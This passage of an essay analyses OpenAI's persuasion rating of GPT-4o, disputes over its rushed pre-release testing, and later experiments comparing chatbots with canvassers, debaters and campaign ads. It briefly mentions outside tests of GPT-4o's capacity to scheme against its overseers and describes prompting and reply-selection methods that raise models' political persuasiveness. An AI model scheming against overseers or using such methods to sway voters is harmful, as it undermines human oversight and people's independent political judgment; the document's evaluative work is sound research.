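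This doesn't make the Low rating a mistake under OpenAI's own rules, which set levels by the quality of the content and treat its low cost as given. But it does mean that the line between 78% and 100% has little to do with how much harm the model could cause. A cheap AI speaker that is two thirds as persuasive as a person is closer to the moderately skilled workforce that OpenAI describes than to one more bad article on the internet, although a campaign would still have to find people willing to listen.

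### The decision and its consequences

Under the framework, OpenAI's Preparedness team runs the tests and keeps the scorecard. The company's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, which weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board of directors can reverse the decision. The leadership can also act without involving the group.

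OpenAI reports that the group recommended rating GPT-4o "borderline medium" for persuasion before mitigations and Low for the other three categories (cybersecurity, biological and similar weapons, and model autonomy). A model's overall rating is that of its highest category, so GPT-4o was rated Medium overall because of its articles and chatbots, even though voice was rated Low.

OpenAI allowed itself to release any model rated Medium or below after mitigations, and GPT-4o met this condition even before them. A High rating would have required tighter security and blocked the release until safeguards brought the risk down to Medium. A Critical rating would have halted further development until safeguards brought the risk down to High. Moving from Low to Medium had no such automatic consequence, so whether 78% should have failed is a separate question from whether OpenAI followed its deployment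 rule.

A developer that wanted to look safe and chose its cut-offs after seeing the results could easily have moved them slightly and rated the text Low. OpenAI pre-registered its thresholds and reported a marginal Medium, which counts in its favour, but only slightly, because the higher rating had no consequence for it except some publicity. Pre-registration would be much more valuable at the border between Medium and High, where the rating could keep a company from releasing a product.

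OpenAI had also promised that qualified outsiders would audit its scorecard tests at intervals set by the Safety Advisory Group. After the text release, METR and Apollo Research, two independent AI testing organizations, examined GPT-4o's ability to act autonomously and to scheme against its overseers. The system card mentions no outside check of the persuasion studies. In the summer of 2024, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute, objected more generally that the public has "no meaningful assurances" that companies follow their internal policies faithfully or use credible methods.

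### The testing schedule in May 2024

Strait's remark appeared in a Washington Post article, reprinted by the Sun Journal, about how OpenAI had tested GPT-4o before its release. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the new Preparedness tests to meet the May launch date, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

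A representative of the Preparedness team confirmed that the tests took place in a single week and called the timing "squeezed", but thought the week was long enough to complete them. The representative said the team had prepared by doing dry runs in the weeks before, booking human evaluators in several cities, and warning the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. By the same account, the team had agreed with the company's leaders in April that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming. An OpenAI spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

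The two sides mostly agree on the facts but disagree about whether a week was enough. For the persuasion study, that depends on what it was meant to measure. An online survey firm can recruit several thousand participants in a few days, so a week is long enough to measure immediate effects, but not to survey people again a week later and analyse their answers. If OpenAI ran the text study in that final week, the schedule would explain why OpenAI reports no follow-up, though it also tested GPT-4o earlier in development and may have studied persuasion then. A short deadline for the Safety Advisory Group would have mattered more for a borderline result than for a clear one, because the group had to judge how much importance to give three wins out of twelve.

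The voice study was probably not rushed. OpenAI later delayed GPT-4o's voice, which would have given it time to switch to party preferences and wait for a second survey. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* treats the delay as another sign of haste, but it can equally be a sign that OpenAI took more care with voice, since Held said the company had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

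### The claim that GPT-4o was High

In the autumn, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) made a more serious allegation in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*. They reported that safety teams had only nine days to test GPT-4o and asked Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. According to their source, OpenAI launched the model before it had entirely finished or verified its tests. A safety researcher later found that the model seemed to exceed the company's threshold for persuasion, and told colleagues that its persuasion risk might be High.

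If that was right, OpenAI had released a model that it should have held back under its own policy. The policy committed OpenAI to "not continue with deployment" of a model rated High until safeguards had lowered the risk, which seems to cover a model already in use.

OpenAI told Kahn and colleagues that the higher ratings came from a methodological flaw in the tests after the launch and did not reflect GPT-4o's actual risk. Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024) mentions an earlier Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite concerns about insufficient testing, and quotes the company's reply that the model was "rated medium on our cautious scale and did not reach high risk levels". OpenAI also said that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely since May. That record is weak evidence about persuasion in particular, because a shift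 of a few points in political opinion would not show up as an incident.

Outsiders can't check the disputed analysis, because Kahn and colleagues don't describe the test or its date and OpenAI didn't identify the flaw. Some flaws would make an AI look like an extraordinary persuader, such as a weak human baseline, or the lack of a control group when opinion was already moving in the direction the AI was arguing for. The August 2024 system card contains no High result, but the researcher may have made the discovery after it came out.

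The published effects give little support to a High rating. A spoken conversation with GPT-4o moved people less than a conversation with another person did, and most of the shift had gone a week later. But an experiment with a single exposure could hardly identify even a human "country-wide change agent". Such people gain influence through large audiences, trust and years of repetition, and one speech by a successful national leader might move a survey sample by only a few points. To test for High, OpenAI must have turned that phrase into a number. Without the number, readers can't tell whether the researcher's result was implausible or whether the threshold was lower than the phrase suggests.

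### Later tests and the end of the category

OpenAI soon moved to other ways of measuring persuasion. In one test for o1, it compared short political social media messages side by side and counted how often each model's message won, which ranks the messages but doesn't measure whether they change anyone's opinion. *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit* describes another test, which compared OpenAI's models with Reddit users. It also reports that OpenAI responded to the continuing Medium rating by monitoring for influence operations and making its reasoning models refuse political persuasion tasks. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework and stopped assessing models for it before release. According to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), OpenAI said it would manage the risk through its terms of service,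 which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and by watching for violations after release. An outside safety researcher found this reasonable because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that it would be "a troubling trend" if companies gave risks a lower priority just as AI systems "seem to be inching up on" them.

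## What independent experiments found against human persuaders

OpenAI found that GPT-4o was no more persuasive than people, but this no longer holds for leading AI models in typed conversation. In experiments that ran from October 2025 to May 2026, these models shifted political opinions more than laypeople, professional canvassers and champion debaters did. The evidence on the 2024 version of GPT-4o is indirect, but it suggests that the chatbot would have been more persuasive than a typical person and about as persuasive as the debaters. AI was about as persuasive as campaign advertisements in March 2025 and more persuasive in August 2025, partly because the advertisements did worse the second time.

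### GPT-4o in the largest experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* is the most informative study of GPT-4o itself, although it had no human persuaders. Its 76,977 participants were British adults from Prolific, an online panel that pays people to take surveys. They rated three statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Those in the main treatment groups then had a typed conversation with one of 19 models, which argued for a fixed position. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards they rated the statements again, and the researchers compared their answers with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

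The study tested two versions of GPT-4o. The version from 6 August 2024, two days before OpenAI published the system card, moved opinion by 8.62 points. The version from 27 March 2025 moved it by 11.76 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.51) and Grok-3 (9.05), which are probably much larger models. The researchers assumed the two versions of GPT-4o were the same size and attributed the difference to post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text. In a direct comparison, the later version led by 3.50 points, more than the 3.19 points the researchers would expect from training a model with a hundred times as much computing power. However, the share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower in the later version.

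A persuasion rating therefore applies to one version of a model and can go out of date while the name stays the same. If GPT-4o's text had been exactly as persuasive as the professional articles in 2024, and the later gain had carried over to OpenAI's test, the March 2025 version would have had about 1.36 times the articles' effect (11.76/8.62).

The format matters about as much. GPT-4o's advantage in conversation over a 200-word message was 2.94 points (41%), and GPT-4.5's was 3.60 points (52%). The researchers point out that smaller studies had not found this. OpenAI based its text rating partly on static articles, which are probably the weaker format. Suppose that it averaged articles and chatbots to reach its aggregate result. If the articles had an effect of $A$ and the chatbots one of $1.41A$, the average would be

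$$\frac{A + 1.41A}{2} \approx 1.2A,$$

or about 15% below what the chatbots could do. A rating based on that average would understate the model's persuasiveness.

### Campaign advertisements

Two studies with overlapping teams compared chatbots with short campaign videos and reached different conclusions. In March 2025, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 5,267 people to a typed conversation with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 30- to 60-second campaign advertisement, or an unrelated video. The chatbot and the advertisement argued for the same policy: lower college fees for undocumented immigrants, keeping the federal minimum wage at $7.25, or letting transgender people use the toilets that match their gender.

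Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 12,988 people in August 2025 for their 2026 benchmark. It used four newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4) and only the first two issues. The table gives the increase in the share of participants who supported the position, in percentage points.

| Experiment and issue | AI | Advertisement | AI's lead (95% interval) |
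|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, immigration | 20.3 | 19.1 | 1.4 (−2.5 to 5.3) |
| March 2025, minimum wage | 12.5 | 9.7 | 2.6 (−0.7 to 5.9) |
| March 2025, transgender rights | 6.0 | 9.8 | −3.6 (−6.7 to −0.5) |
| August 2025, immigration | 20.3 | 13.5 | 6.8 (3.7 to 9.9) |
| August 2025, minimum wage | 13.6 | 5.9 | 7.7 (5.6 to 9.8) |

The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors. The August intervals assume that the AI and advertisement estimates are independent. The March leads come from a direct comparison that adjusts for participants' characteristics, so they differ slightly from the gap between the columns.

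Across all three issues in March, the chatbot trailed the advertisements by 0.1 points, with an interval of about 2 points either way. On the full five-point answer scale, which also captures shifts in opinion among people who don't change sides, the advertisements did slightly better, and the difference was statistically significant.

On immigration, the AI's effect was 20.3 points in both experiments, while the advertisement's effect fell from 19.1 to 13.5, a larger drop than chance would easily produce. Improvement in the models therefore doesn't seem to explain the change by August on this issue. The participants may have differed in some way, or the video may have been less convincing.

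The choice of issues in August also favoured AI because it no longer included transgender rights, the one issue on which the advertisement had clearly won. Without that issue, the chatbot would have led by about 2.1 points in March, with an interval from −0.4 to 4.6.

The minimum-wage comparison in August is weaker than it appears in the table. Because of a technical fault, participants saw a blank page instead of the video advertisement, so Chen and colleagues used the advertisement's effect from the March experiment. They reweighted it to match the new participants, which reduced it from 9.7 points to 5.9 and halved its standard error. Both changes are surprising, because reweighting normally makes an estimate less precise and the researchers describe the differences between the two groups as small. With the original 9.7 points, the AI's lead would be 3.9 points, with an interval from 0.5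 to 7.3.

A further experiment in November 2025, with 6,157 people, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Claude was the most persuasive and Grok the least. Chen and colleagues did not include a comparison with human persuaders because the earlier models had already done better than the advertisements.

The benchmark is good evidence that the mid-2025 models outperformed one short video on immigration, but much weaker evidence that AI had become more persuasive since March. An advertisement of under a minute is also fairly easy to beat, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already matched the teacher's three-minute video in 2024.

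### People paid to persuade

An AI's lead over an advertisement may come from its ability to reply. Experiments in which people and AI both hold typed conversations remove this difference in format.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people from Prolific and made 354 of them persuaders. The other 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took it alone, while the rest could chat with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader had to promote one answer, which was right about half the time. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they promoted, and quiz takers earned money for right answers.

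Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time when Claude argued for it and 59.9% when a person did, a difference of 7.6 points (4.7 to 10.6). The gap was 3.5 points when the promoted answer was right and 10.3 when it was wrong. Many people would have chosen the promoted answer anyway, so the relative effect has to be measured against people who took the quiz alone. Compared with that group, Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points when arguing for wrong answers and human persuaders lowered it by 7.8, so Claude's effect was 194% of theirs. When arguing for right answers, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points and human persuaders raised it by 7.8, so Claude's effect was 156% of theirs.

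In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 had no significant overall lead over the human persuaders, but this comparison was less reliable because the human results came from the earlier experiment.

Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 points and falling by about one point with each question, while the human persuaders stayed as effective. Quiz takers followed Claude's advice less often after they had been confident that it was promoting a wrong answer. An experiment with a single conversation per participant could not detect this decline.

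It is uncertain how far this applies to politics. Quiz questions have right answers, and a fluent partner may just seem better informed. The human persuaders also had no particular skill, and wrote an average of 14 words per chat, compared with Claude's 70.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues addressed the question of skill by using progressively stronger human persuaders. In three experiments on ten British policy issues, they measured participants' opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. Participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a nonpolitical topic.

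The human persuaders came from five groups:

- Random laypeople were ordinary Prolific members on an hourly wage, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth.
- Selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed in a four-round persuasion tournament.
- Elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them.
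- Coached debaters were 43 of the same people, who returned for eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI and see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations.
- Professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and earned £140 an hour.

All but the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

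| Human persuaders | Number | Human effect (95% interval) | AI's lead (95% interval) | AI's relative effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) | 274% |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) | 186% |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) | 178% |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) | 155% |
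| Coached debaters | 43 | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) | 142% |

The last column shows the AI effect as a share of the human effect, the measure by which OpenAI put GPT-4o's voice conversations at 65%. Even the most persuasive of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI systems in those experiments.

In the donation experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation from participants' £1 bonuses by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1). Participants were deciding about real money, but at most £1, so the result is weak evidence about whether someone would change their vote.

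The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Spoken conversation sets a similar limit, which fits OpenAI's result that did not find an advantage for GPT-4o's voice.

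This shows that the AI was no more persuasive per word than the debaters, though its lead isn't artificial, since a campaign's chatbot would be just as fast. The rules probably also held the human persuaders back. They could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and the canvassers, who normally persuade people face to face, had to do it in writing.

### Where this leaves GPT-4o

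The AI persuaders in this research were six models, including a version of GPT-4o, so the averages don't describe GPT-4o alone. They can be roughly compared with the 8.62 points that the August 2024 version achieved in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, because both studies recruited British participants from Prolific, allowed two to ten turns, and averaged three answers on the same kind of scale.

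On that comparison, GPT-4o's chatbot was well ahead of the random laypeople (4.7), somewhat ahead of the canvassers (6.9), about level with the debaters (8.3), and behind the debaters after coaching (9.7). The March 2025 version (11.76) was ahead of them all. The issues and control groups differed, so gaps of a point or two mean little, but GPT-4o's lead over the laypeople was nearly 4 points.

One of OpenAI's benchmarks for a Medium rating was a one-to-one conversation with a typical, randomly assigned person. The random laypeople fit that description closely, and GPT-4o's effect was about 183% of theirs (8.62/4.7). If OpenAI had compared its chatbots with such people instead of professional articles, it would probably have found the chatbots clearly more persuasive, and text would have rated a comfortable Medium instead of a "marginal" one.

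### Better models, better prompts or different people

The later results could be stronger because the models improved, researchers prompted or trained them to persuade, or the models were compared with different people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that results of comparisons between AI and people varied widely, and that the context of each study explained much of the variation.

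The human baseline has the largest visible influence on the results. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect stayed about the same while the human effect doubled from random laypeople to coached debaters, which cut the AI's effect relative to the human effect from 274% to 142%. In the March and August experiments with advertisements, the difference on immigration also came entirely from a change in the human effect. But a weak baseline can't explain why AI also beat the debaters, who had more skill, preparation and reward than the people in most earlier studies.

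Evidence that better models are more persuasive is mixed. The 3.50-point gain between two versions of GPT-4o shows that a developer's training can make a model much more persuasive, perhaps unintentionally. General progress predicts persuasiveness less reliably. Among models post-trained by their developers, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that a tenfold increase in training compute added only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. In the two studies with advertisements, Claude Sonnet 4 had larger effects than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both shared issues (22.4 against 20.3, and 15.9 against 12.5), but both differences could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability made models substantially more persuasive, but these numbers support that claim only weakly.

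The prompt can affect persuasion as much as the model does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, each model received one of eight persuasion strategies at random. A prompt to present facts and evidence had an effect of 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than the simple instruction, and personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

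Hackenburg and colleagues used the facts-and-evidence prompt for all their political conversations. The AI's effect there was about 12.9 points, 4.3 more than that of the August 2024 GPT-4o. The prompt might account for up to half of this rise, since it was worth about 2.3 points on average in the earlier study. (It helped the August version less than the later one.)

However, no prompt is best for every model. Chen and colleagues found that the same facts-and-evidence instructions roughly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 points with a plain prompt to 11.0. If OpenAI's undisclosed prompt suited GPT-4o badly, its chatbots could have been much less persuasive than they would have been with a better one.

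Training a model to persuade helped weak models most. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* describes a method in which a second model predicts which of at least 12 possible replies will be most convincing, and the chatbot sends that one. For models from the leading companies, the gain averaged only 0.6 points. But the method raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, as much as GPT-4o achieved in August 2024. A rating of GPT-4o is therefore little reassurance about what others can do with a small model that anyone can download.

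None of these studies had both the 2024 version of GPT-4o and a current model argue with the same prompts, on the same issues, against the same human persuaders. Separating the three explanations properly would take an experiment that did.

### Whether people would choose to listen

All these experiments paid people to take part and relied on forced exposure. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that people kept talking well beyond the required two turns, which suggests that they found the conversations interesting, but they had already set aside the time. The researchers doubt that many people would sustain long, demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey.

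Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 by advertising a conversation about immigration with a chatbot on Meta's platforms. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and produced 650 clicks, but only 55 conversations in which the user wrote anything, about one for every 264 accounts. When the researchers offered $1 for taking part, 248 people took the survey. In 59% of the conversations the user still wrote nothing, and only 73 people wrote at least two messages.

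From these figures they estimated the cost of persuading one voter by dividing the cost of reaching one person by the share of people reached who were persuaded. A conversation through the unpaid advertisements cost $3.68, and the surveys suggested a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, which gives $3.68/0.05 ≈ $74. Across three ways of recruiting people, the estimates for chatbots ranged from $48 to $74, compared with $100 for a conventional video advertisement.

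The comparison depends heavily on one assumption. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive in real life, when it runs before a YouTube clip that someone actually wants to watch. The median answer was 14%, but the calculation uses the lowest, 1%. It assumes that the chatbot keeps 100% of its effect. With the experts' median, the video's effect would be 0.7 percentage points instead of 0.05, and at the same price of 5 cents per showing it would cost

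$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 \times 0.14} \approx \$7$$

per persuaded voter. The video would then be about seven to ten times cheaper than the chatbot. Discounting the chatbot's effect as well would widen the gap, and the researchers did find that people who came from Meta engaged less with the chatbot than survey participants did.

A campaign's effect also depends on how many people it can reach. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing their paid invitation to 130 million American adults would lead to about 1.1 million real conversations and 57,000 changed votes. That many votes in the right places could decide a close election, but winning them would take an enormous campaign.

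These results give little reason to treat a lead of 4 or 5 points in a survey as a lead of the same size in an election. But they come from early 2025 and from strangers who saw an advertisement for a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI can reach voters without such an advertisement: political campaigns reportedly use it to exchange text messages with voters, and hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. Someone who asks a chatbot about a candidate has already chosen to listen, but the chatbot will usually have no instruction to persuade, so its influence depends largely on the company that trains it.

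The same limit affects the comparison with people. Part of a canvasser's skill is getting a stranger to stop and talk, which the AI did not have to do in these experiments.
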